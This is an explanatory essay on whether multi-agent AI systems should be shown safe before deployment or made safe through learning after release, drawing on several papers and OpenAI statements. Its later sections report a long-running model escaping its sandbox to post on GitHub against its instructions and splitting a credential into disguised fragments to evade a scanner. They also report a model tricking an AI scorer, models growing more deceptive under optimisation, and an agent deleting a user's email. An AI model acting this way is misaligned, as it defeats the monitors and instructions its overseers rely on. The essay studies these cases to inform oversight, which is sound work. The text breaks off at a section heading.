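# Should multi-agent AI systems be made safe before deployment, or through learning after release?

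## What is being deployed, and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. A **multi-agent system** consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, and it can behave in ways its makers didn't see when they tested each agent alone. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about how to respond. Some hold that a developer should show such a system to be safe before anyone uses it. Others hold that much of what one would need to know can be learned only in use, as agents, people and institutions adjust to one another.

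In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that already process documents, answer customers and write production code. They expect these agents to increasingly deal with the agents of partners, customers and suppliers, and warn of failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

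### One agent, several agents, a society

A bakery might give a program a standing instruction to keep enough flour in stock and pay as little as possible for it. The program reads the stock level, requests prices from two mills, places an order, checks whether the delivery came, and starts again. This program is an **AI agent**, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Its core is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Reid and colleagues describe the agent's cycle as planning, acting and observing the outcome, and they don't count a system without this cycle as an agent. A chatbot that answers one question and stops therefore doesn't qualify. The model plans, and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into real orders and feeds back the results.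 The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

Now suppose that nine other bakeries do the same, and that the mills use agents to quote their prices. Nobody designed or runs the result as one system, but each agent's orders change what the others find on the market. It is still a multi-agent system, because the term covers agents run by one operator or by many. Reid and colleagues sort such systems by who can govern them. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when a bakery chain has one agent to forecast sales and another to buy. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, say a trading platform for flour. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. A bakery has less control over the system at each of these steps, because it can always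 switch off its own agent but never the mill's.

An **agent society** is a large, lasting multi-agent system in which agents communicate, imitate, trade or compete without a fixed script. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four stricter requirements. First, each agent must have an objective that it can pursue even against the other agents or the platform, which excludes a software team of planner, executor and reviewer agents that only serve one project. Second, the agents must operate under shared rules. Third, they must make their own decisions, which excludes trading programs that rigidly execute a firm's strategy. Fourth, there must be many agents in sustained contact. Two or three agents negotiating a price fail this last requirement because they are too few, and the chatbots that serve billions of people fail it because they have no lasting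 influence on one another. Lee and colleagues conclude that no system yet meets all four requirements.

Under their second requirement, a crowd of agents dealing with one another across the open internet, with no common rules and no way to settle disputes, does not count as a society. For safety purposes, that crowd may well be the hardest case, so the looser definition, which includes it, is more useful.

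### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Suppose the mills that supply the ten bakeries can ship 100 sacks of flour a week, ten to each bakery. After a rumour of late deliveries, every agent orders a second week's supply as a reserve, and total orders rise to 200 sacks. The mills can still send only 100, so each agent receives half of what it ordered. If the agents treat a short delivery as evidence of a shortage, they will order still more the following week, even though no harvest has failed. A developer who had tested any one of these agents alone, against a simulated mill with a full warehouse, would have thought its ordering prudent.

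This is called **non-compositional safety**, meaning that a group of agents can be unsafe even though each member passes its own safety tests. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete. The run on flour is a case of conflict, since each agent serves a different owner. If the mills' agents settled into keeping prices high, that would be collusion. Making every agent perfectly faithful to its own owner would not prevent either problem.

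In the AI Village, a long-running project, 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents and work on common goals for eight hours a day. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic refusal. The agents saved the reply to memory as evidence that the tool was useful and repeated this in later outreach. By the end, they were telling prospective users that Heifer's teams relied on the tool to check more than 100 million people. Kozobarich attributes many of the Village's failures to the group rather than to individual agents. However, the Village is not a controlled experiment, and a single agent with a faulty memory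 file might have inflated the claim on its own.

Heifer had not agreed to let anyone use its name. A **spillover** is an effect on people, organisations or shared services that did not choose to take part in a deployment. In the flour market, a spillover would affect a school kitchen that owns no agent, orders by telephone, and finds the mills sold out.

### Where testing ends and deployment begins

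To say that safety should come "before deployment", we need to know when deployment starts. In training, a developer adjusts the model itself. In testing, the developer gives the system tasks and watches what it does, ideally inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that the system cannot leave. **Deployment** is putting the system to real use, either internally, when a company's own staff give it real work, or through a public release to outside users.

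An agent can affect outsiders before it is released, because agents are of little use without tools, and the tools often connect to the internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, during an internal evaluation, got round its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other people working on the same problem had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. This complicates the case for more testing before release, because the tests themselves can put outsiders at risk when containment fails.

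The line also blurs because agents keep changing after release. Many keep notes of past work and read them at the start of the next session, so their behaviour can shift without retraining, and a safety certificate issued before release may no longer describe them accurately. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) discuss systems that keep producing novel behaviour with no fixed goal, and they see agents with lasting memory as a partial step toward such systems. They argue that verifying an open-ended system's safety once, on the day of deployment, is not enough.

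### Learning from use, and the dilemma of control

**Co-learning** is the mutual adaptation of agents, users and institutions through repeated interaction. The term comes from research on teams that pair a person with a machine. The scoping review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) applies it to teams in which both members benefit by learning from each other. In the debate over deployment, it has come to cover whole societies. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says one reason to launch products "early and often" is to give society and the technology time to co-evolve.

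The corresponding policy is **iterative deployment**, which Fortune (2025) explains as releasing AI systems, learning from how users interact with them, and using that evidence to refine the safety measures. A **staged release** is more demanding because the developer widens access, numbers or permissions only after the previous stage has met stated conditions. The two are easy to confuse. A company that releases a model every few months and reads the complaints is deploying iteratively, but its releases are staged only if some result would have stopped the next one.

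Both policies face a problem older than AI agents, now called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, but its effects are hard to foresee until many people use it. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the first month of the flour market, the ten bakeries could have capped every agent's reserve with a small change to its instructions, but nobody had thought of it. Three years later everybody understands the problem, but the mills have closed their telephone desks and a dozen firms must agree on the new rule.

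The **Collingridge dilemma** is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee before it is widely used and hard to correct afterward. Much of the dispute over multi-agent systems is about which of these problems people fear more. Those who want proof of safety first worry that systems will become too entrenched to fix. Those who want to learn from use worry that too little is known before release, and that rules will be written for dangers that never arrive while the real ones go unnoticed. Iterative deployment is meant to avoid the dilemma by keeping each step small enough to reverse. Whether a step is reversible depends partly on who controls the agents, and in an open environment no single developer controls them all.

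### The two views

The **precondition view** is that a developer must show that a multi-agent system is adequately safe before deploying it. Groups of agents can fail in ways that testing each agent separately does not reveal, and the harm may spread or become entrenched before anyone can correct it.

The **learning-after-release view** is that people can discover some important safety measures only through real use, because the relevant behaviour does not exist until agents, users and institutions have adapted to one another. On this view, developers should release systems in steps, watch them closely, and base later safeguards on what they find.

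Few developers say that safety can wait, although critics of the second view often describe it as safety "deferred". OpenAI, the company most closely associated with learning by release, asserts in *How we think about safety and alignment* that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and commits itself there to assessments both before and after deployment. In its account of the GitHub episode, it calls tests before deployment essential, though incomplete. An earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argues for a gradual transition in which society and AI "co-evolve" while the stakes are fairly low. It also calls independent audits before the release of new systems important, and says that the company would change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. These are the company's descriptions of itself, and they do not settle how much testing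 is enough.

It is harder to find an author who argues outright for leaving safety to later co-learning. The mathematician David Mumford comes closest in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026). He argues that people take some twenty years to become competent agents among other people, and that they do so through experience, mistakes and the reactions of others. He concludes that an AI office assistant will have to start as an apprentice, learn the jobs and personalities of its co-workers, and remember its whole history, "especially its mistakes". If he is right, some of what makes an agent safe to work with cannot be learned from reading or in a laboratory. But Mumford calls the path ahead perilous and never says that safety can wait, and an apprentice ordinarily works under supervision.

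Sheth and colleagues also respond to a bolder opposing view, that cooperation may emerge among interacting agents on its own and improve safety without explicit constraints. This is their summary of a view they oppose, so it is weak evidence that anyone would rely on the idea when deploying a system.

The precondition view is also less strict than it sounds. Sheth and colleagues do not want broad limits on the development of open-ended systems, and they ask for oversight that continues and adapts after deployment. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) recommends both iterative deployment and certifying agents before deployment among its next steps. So hardly anyone argues for releasing systems without testing them, or for testing them without learning more after release. The disagreement is over how much evidence developers should provide, which group of agents it should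 cover, how many people may be exposed to those agents before it is provided, and who should bear any harm the evidence failed to predict.

### An outline of dates

- **February 2019.** OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2. Citing concern about malicious uses, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) withholds the full model and offers a much smaller one.
- **Later in 2019.** Larger versions follow in steps, under what OpenAI calls a staged release strategy; it warns that misuse or a partner's findings could still change the plan. The complete model comes out in November, according to the encyclopaedia article *GPT-2*.
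- **June 2020.** OpenAI begins to give developers and researchers access to its models through an online interface, and later describes its approach to deployment as one of "continuous iteration".
- **February 2025.** Hammond and colleagues publish their survey of multi-agent risks. Sheth and colleagues first post their case for safety before deployment, which a major machine-learning conference accepts for 2026.
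- **March 2025.** OpenAI's statement on safety and alignment attributes its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AI would advance in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accuses the company of rewriting that history, as Fortune reports. The stepwise releases of 2019 do look more like an early form of iterative deployment than like its opposite.
- **February 2026.** With Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, already open, *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) offers a theoretical argument that agent societies which evolve by themselves are inherently unsafe, even when their first members are not.
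- **July 2026.** After incidents that its tests had not anticipated, OpenAI reports that it paused internal access to a long-running model, added safeguards and restored limited use. Each side can claim the episode as evidence.
- **August 2026.** Reid and colleagues publish their framework for agents that cross organisational boundaries.

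## The case for safety as a precondition

The most developed argument for the precondition view is Sheth and colleagues' position paper on open-ended agents, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. They ask how useful a safety certificate is for a system that never stops inventing things. Their formal argument applies to single agents as much as to groups. Hammond and colleagues describe the mechanisms that concern groups, including one by which release itself can make agents worse.

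### Novel and learnable

Sheth and colleagues adopt a definition in which an open-ended system continuously generates artifacts that are novel and learnable to an observer. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a program, a scientific hypothesis, or a new way of buying flour. The observer watches the artifacts up to a time $t$ and forms a predictive state $M_t$, which contains all her expectations about later artifacts. A loss $L$ measures how far those expectations are from the artifact that appears.

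Suppose she stops watching at time $t$. The system is **novel** if, for every later artifact $A_s$, there is a still later artifact $A_u$ that she will on average predict worse:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_s)] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_u)]$$

Now suppose she keeps watching until time $s$. The system is **learnable** if the extra observation always improves her predictions of what comes afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_s, A_u)] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_u)] \quad \text{for all } t < s < u$$

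A thermostat isn't novel, because it stops surprising anyone after a day of watching. Watching television static for an hour doesn't help anyone predict the next minute, so static isn't learnable. A group of purchasing agents that kept devising new strategies, each of which made sense in hindsight, would be both novel and learnable. Both properties depend on the observer, so the choice of inspector affects the verdict. A strategy that surprises a baker may be routine to a commodities regulator.

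Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but they expect current agents that keep memories or rewrite their own instructions to show the same problems in a weaker form.

### How a certificate expires

Let $h(A_s)$ be the harm that a future artifact does. The risk that the observer estimates at time $t$ is the harm she expects, given what she has seen:

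$$R_t(A_s) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_s) \mid M_t]$$

She accepts the artifact as safe if this risk is no greater than some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if there are moments $t < s < u$ for which

$$R_t(A_s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_u) > \epsilon$$

Suppose again that there are ten bakeries, and that their agents now devise a new buying strategy every week. An inspector who has watched for ten weeks will tolerate an expected harm to outsiders of 100 dollars a week. She fears a strategy that buys up the mills' stock and costs schools and hospitals 5,000 dollars. She puts the chance of this in week 12 at 1%, so the risk is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 dollars and the strategy passes. She is less sure about later weeks, so she adds 0.1 percentage points for each week after week 12. By week 40 the chance is 3.8% and the risk is 190 dollars. A certificate based on her week 12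 estimate would be valid only through week 22, when the risk reaches her limit of 100 dollars.

The definition of open-endedness doesn't guarantee this outcome. Novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict, but an agent can keep writing ever stranger poems without hurting anyone. The inspector's rising percentages were an extra assumption. Sheth and colleagues concede that a parallel formula, which replaces harm with a measure of misalignment with human values, doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

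The formula also misses some failures because both of its estimates come from the same moment, $t$. An inspector who looked ahead to week 40 would see the failure coming and could put an expiry date on her certificate. A failure she can't foresee is more worrying. Suppose that in week 10 she puts the chance for week 40 at only 1%, and that in week 25 the agents begin to place orders under several names, which she had never imagined they would do. Her estimate for week 40 jumps to 10%, or 500 dollars. The formula doesn't count this as a failure because it never compares her old estimate with her new one. To catch this case it would need both $R_t(A_u) \le \epsilon$ and $R_s(A_u) > \epsilon$. This second condition fits the paper's prose better than the printed one does, because the prose emphasizes discoveries that nobody could assess in advance.

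### The risks that follow

One can at least expect an agent that maximises a fixed reward to do whatever earns that reward. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system is not predictable even in this way, and that the pressure for novelty pushes its behaviour further from anything seen before. They cite an agent running on the program OpenClaw that lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's email. Open-ended systems are also harder to control. Rules strict enough to prevent every bad surprise would also prevent the good ones that people build these systems to produce, and rules that suited the agents in their first month may no longer serve their purpose once the agents and their surroundings have changed.

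Alignment ordinarily means matching an agent's behaviour to a written objective. It also takes a different form here, because nobody writes an objective and values come from whatever the process keeps, copies and builds on. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want sugar. Sheth and colleagues give non-compositional safety one short paragraph, although it is the central problem for multi-agent systems.

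The paper argues that accidents in open-ended systems are hard to trace. Investigators like to rerun the events with one thing changed, but in these systems a small change cascades, so the rerun no longer follows the original events and the cause stays hidden. Learning safety from incidents after release requires finding out why they happened, so this difficulty supports the precondition view more strongly than the paper recognizes.

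One remaining risk is that open-ended search is expensive. FunSearch, a system that searches for new computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find one useful method for packing items into bins. This expense requires budgeting but hardly justifies delaying deployment. The more serious risks are that new artifacts may appear faster than institutions can adapt to them, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for the results.

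Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which gaining on two always means losing on the third. They call this structural but offer no proof. Such a trade-off applies only to a system that is already as good as it can be on all three counts. A developer who fixes a careless security hole gains safety without giving up speed or novelty. The practical advice Sheth and colleagues draw from the triangle is more modest and sensible. They recommend allowing more exploration in art and games, and less in science, robotics or medicine, where failures could be severe or irreversible.

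### What should come first

The paper is inconsistent about what should wait until the risks are addressed. The title refers to deployment, the abstract to "large-scale deployment", and the introduction says the risks should be addressed "before further development". The introduction's version is hard to reconcile with the authors' denial that they want broad limits on development. The abstract's version fits the rest of the paper best, and it leaves room for small trials.

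Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to mandate audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. They say companies that deploy these systems should build and rigorously test oversight mechanisms, and should assess social and catastrophic risks with outside parties, academics and governments. They also want the public to have a say. The technical measures they suggest include lightweight monitors that screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, limits on how far a system may stray from behaviour known to be safe and on how much each artifact may differ from the last, and deliberate attacks on the whole evolving process instead of on a frozen copy of the model. They don't present these as complete solutions, and they don't propose a value for $\epsilon$, say who should set it, or name a test that would settle whether a given system passes.

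They reply to three opposing views. One is that cooperation will emerge unaided. They answer that coordination in a controlled setting may not carry over to long-running, loosely constrained systems, where group dynamics can also amplify failures. This is a good answer, but if it is right, a clean record in tests before release is also weak evidence that a group will behave well afterwards.

Other researchers value open-ended methods as a safety tool because they can generate unusual attacks that help harden a model. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but add that the same inventiveness produces failures under conditions nobody has tested. Sceptics suspect that nobody can constrain such systems effectively and that caution will only slow useful work. The reply is that early analysis preserves the benefits and avoids a rush of overregulation after an accident. This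 addresses the complaint about delay but not the one about futility, because if no constraint can hold a system, careful analysis will only establish that nobody should deploy it.

Their list omits the view that supporters of safety as a precondition most need to answer, which is that real use is a main source of safety knowledge.

### How interaction produces failure

Hammond and colleagues attribute miscoordination, conflict and collusion to seven risk factors, which can overlap and don't depend much on the agents' goals.

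| Risk factor | How it leads to failure | Example from Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold private information and misread or deceive one another | Two driving models, one trained on US rules and one on Indian rules, failed to clear the way for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations; models without this training failed in 2 of 40 |
| Network effects | Small errors, or small changes in who deals with whom, spread through the group | Over eight successive AI rewrites of 100 news articles, correct answers to factual questions fell from about 96% to under 60% |
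| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with unwelcome traits | In a repeated cooperation game over several generations, Claude models kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 models started near 70% and declined |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in feedback loops | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", in which the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes |
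| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats that they can't take back | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | The group acquires abilities or goals that no member has | None among advanced AI agents; the comparison is with termites building a mound |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine agents or exploit the links between them | A capable, cautious model and a weaker, less cautious one together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts; each alone managed it in under 3% |

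This evidence is uneven. The driving experiment used an old model, GPT-3.5, and the researchers deliberately trained the two copies on incompatible rules. It proves that competent drivers can fail together, but provides little evidence of how often they would. The flash crash was a real event, but later studies concluded that the algorithms worsened it without causing it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the risks they describe have not yet emerged, and that they almost entirely neglect possible benefits, such as greater robustness and wider access to what AI can offer. The researchers found the driving failure by putting two models together in a simulation, which any developer could do before release.

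### When release does the selecting

Selection matters most for the choice between the two views. Hammond and colleagues compare it to evolution. Training shapes the individual agent, and afterwards developers, customers and regulators decide which agents to keep, copy, ban or replace, based partly on how the agents perform in use. Repeatedly releasing and observing agents therefore also selects for certain traits, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. Where agents compete for a limited resource, or their makers rank them against one another, the survivors may be the more aggressive or deceptive ones.

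Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, show how exact the comparison with training can be. People publish the outputs of a language model that they find useful and throw away the rest. The published outputs end up on the web, and the developer trains the next model on them. In reinforcement learning, a trainer gives each attempt $y$ at a task $x$ a reward $r$ and adjusts the model $\pi$ in the direction

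$$r \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

which makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is 1 for an output that people keep and 0 for one that they discard, the discarded outputs drop out of the sum. What remains is ordinary training on the kept ones. Repeated release thus amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody wrote down, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that this hidden reward could pull against a model's safety training.

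To test how strongly selection through use can change a model, researchers let a small model attempt 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, kept only the correct solutions, trained the next generation on them and repeated this five times. The number of solved puzzles rose by 196% in two domains and by 401% in the third. But a program that recognised correct plans without error did the selecting, the researchers tested the model on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, and they did not measure harm. The experiment shows that selection through use can change a model a great deal, though the direction of the change depends on what people select for.

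El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The figures are relative increases, so disinformation that nearly tripled may still be rare. Real customers might also complain after a bad purchase, which the simulated ones don't do.

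The best reply to this argument is that selection can also favour safety, if the people choosing agents notice harm and stop choosing the ones that cause it. But in the flour market, a baker judges her agent by whether the flour arrives and what it costs. The school cook who finds the mills sold out isn't a customer of any of the agents, so her trouble doesn't count against them. Selection through use is therefore likely to correct harms to users, but to overlook or even reward harms to everyone else.

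### Irreversible harm

The general case for requiring safety before deployment begins with irreversibility. If a mistake can't be undone, the chance to avoid it has a value of its own. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out for environmental decisions in 1974, as *Metis AI* (2026) recounts. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later generalised it, arguing that anyone who makes an irreversible commitment gives up the option of deciding later with better information, and should weigh that loss in the decision.

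Suppose a trading platform can admit purchasing agents now or in a year. Admitting them has a 90% chance of going well, with a value of 100, and a 10% chance of causing permanent damage, with a value of −600. The expected value of opening now is 90 − 60 = 30. Waiting reduces the benefit by a fifth, to 80, but allows time for a study that, we assume, shows which outcome to expect. The platform then opens only if the study shows that all will go well, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 80 = 72. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though opening now also has a positive expected value.

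Small changes reverse this result. If the platform could repair the damage for 50, opening now would be worth 90 − 5 = 85, more than waiting. If the year's study revealed nothing, the platform would face the same risk for a smaller gain, and waiting would be worth only 72 − 60 = 12. The argument therefore depends on both the harm being irreversible and the platform learning something during the delay. People who favour learning after release mainly doubt that much can be learned by waiting.

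In 1979 the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed what he called a heuristics of fear, which gives disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. The precautionary principle in international law is a milder version of this idea. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) separates two questions about the principle: whether it requires governments to regulate AI against potentially irreversible damage or only justifies their doing so, and how much cost-benefit analysis should count.

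Some harms from groups of agents are irreversible, and how many is an empirical question. Nobody can recall private data once it has leaked, and Hammond and colleagues note that agents may be hard to curtail after release, especially when anyone can download them. But a wrong order for flour is easy to refund. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports strict conditions for some deployments and very light ones for others.

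### Outsiders who never agreed

A company that relies on learning after release is experimenting on people, including some who never agreed to take part. A customer who lets an agent manage her orders has accepted some risk in exchange for some benefit, but the school cook never accepted the risk and gets no benefit.

Privacy shows how such harm can build up even when no single system is at fault. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output from a system. Suppose ten systems hold data about the same person, and each can change that probability by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. Together they can change the probability of their combined outputs by a factor of up to $e^{1}$, or about 2.72. The person has then lost much of her protection even though each operator has met its guarantee, and no one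 asked her to approve the combination. Hammond and colleagues point to this compounding, and expect it to be worst where nobody controls how many systems deal with the same people.

Compensating outsiders after a harm might make up for their not having consented to the risk, but they may never be compensated. According to Hammond and colleagues, the developer and the user may both escape liability if neither intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it. The unpredictability that makes these systems dangerous to outsiders therefore also makes compensation harder to claim.

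Taken strictly, the argument from consent would require agreement from every person an agent might affect, which would forbid nearly all agents and most other economic activity. Governments license new drivers, for example, without asking pedestrians. The argument still supports a demand for fairness, which means a stricter limit on the risk to people who have neither a choice nor a share in the benefit, and some way for them to be heard before the limit is set.

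### The cost of correcting later

The third premise is that systems become hard to change once people are used to them and depend on them, which is the half of the Collingridge dilemma that worries the precondition side. Hammond and colleagues observe that many everyday arrangements work only because people are slow. An assistant program could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and cancel all but one at the last minute. If many did so, restaurants would probably demand deposits from everybody, including guests who book by telephone, and withdrawing the programs a year later would not by itself end the deposits. Many agents are also likely to run on a few underlying models that other businesses build on, and correcting a model becomes more disruptive as more agents and businesses depend on it.

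Sheth and colleagues also warn that people who live with large numbers of machine-made artifacts may gradually adapt their standards to them. Correcting problems after release depends on someone recognising that things have gone wrong, and people whose expectations have shifted along with their agents may not notice. This is speculative and hard to test, but it would be a reason to write down before release what counts as failure, while people still remember what they wanted.

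Dependence grows with scale and time, so this premise is a strong argument against a rapid release to millions of people but gives little reason to oppose a trial with ten bakeries that can still do business by phone.

### What "safe enough" could mean

Defenders of learning after release could also use this formal argument. Sheth and colleagues accept that a check before release can't be sufficient if certificates expire as systems evolve. They seem not to notice that their learnability condition gives the other side further support. Under the paper's definition, an observer who has watched for longer always predicts better, so the best-informed judgement is always a later one.

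Supporters of safety as a precondition can answer that the formula also allows for observing agents in a sandbox before release. This helps to the extent that agents develop there as they would outside, but the paper's warning about controlled settings applies here too, so at least some of the observation has to happen in real use.

A developer can still show before deployment that oversight will work. The certificate would then cover oversight as well as the agents' present behaviour. In the flour market, the inspector found the risk acceptable until week 22. If withdrawing the agents and reopening the telephone lines takes three weeks, she must decide by week 19 whether to renew. Before the launch, she would want evidence that her monitors can detect tricks such as orders under false names, and that the withdrawal has worked in a rehearsal. A deployment would be safe enough if the estimated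 risk stays under the limit until the next inspection, and if somebody can detect and stop an unexpected failure before it does permanent damage.

This standard has difficulties. The inspector needs to know how quickly risk grows, but the definition of novelty implies only that harder-to-predict artifacts will appear, not when. Limiting how much the agents may change between inspections would help, but would make them somewhat less useful. The risk formula also uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 5,000 dollars the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of losing 5 million. Both come to 50 dollars, although the larger loss might ruin the town permanently. Anyone concerned about irreversible harm will want a separate limit on the worst outcome.

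People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so other AI systems will do much of the oversight, and these can fail too. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to trick language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another AI would score the reviews, the model tried to trick the scorer in about 4% of cases, and some reviews received 1,000 points on a scale that ended at 10. When told that a human would score them, it never tried. The models were weak and the trick was in the training material, but a developer who relies on AI monitors should have to show that the monitors can withstand manipulation by the agents they watch.

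The hardest requirement to meet is the ability to stop the system. A company that runs every agent in its own warehouse can install a shutdown switch and rehearse using it. On the open internet, nobody can withdraw every agent, so no single developer could truthfully certify that the group meets the requirement. Making safety a precondition would therefore amount to a ban there, unless shared means of control were in place first, such as the identity marks and methods of undoing actions that Hammond and colleagues propose.

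## The case for learning safety after release

Nobody can rehearse withdrawing every agent from the open internet. Supporters of learning after release think there is much else that developers can't rehearse, because they can't observe how customers, competitors and regulators respond to a group of agents that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made similar arguments for years. Several researchers agree about these limits but reach quite different conclusions about what a developer should do before release.

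### OpenAI's doctrine

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI proposed to deploy less powerful AI systems and learn from them before deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It worried that a society with no experience of weaker systems would have to get everything right on the first attempt. It added that most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience.

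OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes how the company put this policy into practice. The company wrote that testers can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It therefore released systems to gradually more people, with "substantial safeguards in place". It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before its public release. Customers used the models through OpenAI's own services, so the company could watch for misuse and respond to what people actually did. It also argued that society needs time to adjust, and that everyone affected should have a significant say.

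By 2025 OpenAI had added a theory of how AI progresses to its argument. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which developers could practise for only by treating weak systems with more caution than their power warranted. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Whether people thought the release of ChatGPT harmful or instructive, it says, depended on whether they expected a sudden leap or gradual progress. OpenAI also warned that findings from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks ever outweighed its benefits, the company might restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

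Brundage, OpenAI's former policy head, also objected to the burden of proof. Fortune reported that he thought the 2025 statement pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His criticism fits the statement's tone better than the company's rules. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for deployment. The doctrine therefore already included preconditions, but they depend on the capability of an individual model. Ten ordinary purchasing agents that together corner the flour market would be unlikely to trigger them.

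### A long-running model in limited use

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, gives a detailed example of the doctrine. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company allowed limited internal use and monitored it. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways out.

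The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told it to report its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, after spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that would let it post there. Six successive record entries cited the posting. One came from Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, which another firm was testing on the same contest. Opus read the leaked entry, built on the discovery and credited it, so one company's agent had altered the work of another's without either company planning it.

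In another case, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them from the servers that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A control that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss such a plan, because each step may look acceptable.

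OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, after finding that its models got worse at this as tasks went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

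These results are less reassuring than they sound. OpenAI published no rates for the replay and acknowledged that the model might not attempt the same misbehaviour again. One "low-severity" miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was permitted to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A replay also checks for known failures, whereas OpenAI concluded from the episode that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

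It is also unclear how much of this came from use rather than testing. The GitHub posting happened during an internal evaluation, and the credential incident involved an evaluation's servers. A sceptic could conclude that OpenAI needed longer tests in a better sandbox before letting staff use the model. The episode is fairly good evidence for monitored use in small steps with a working way to stop, which OpenAI had because it controlled all access to the model.

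### Safeguards move into training

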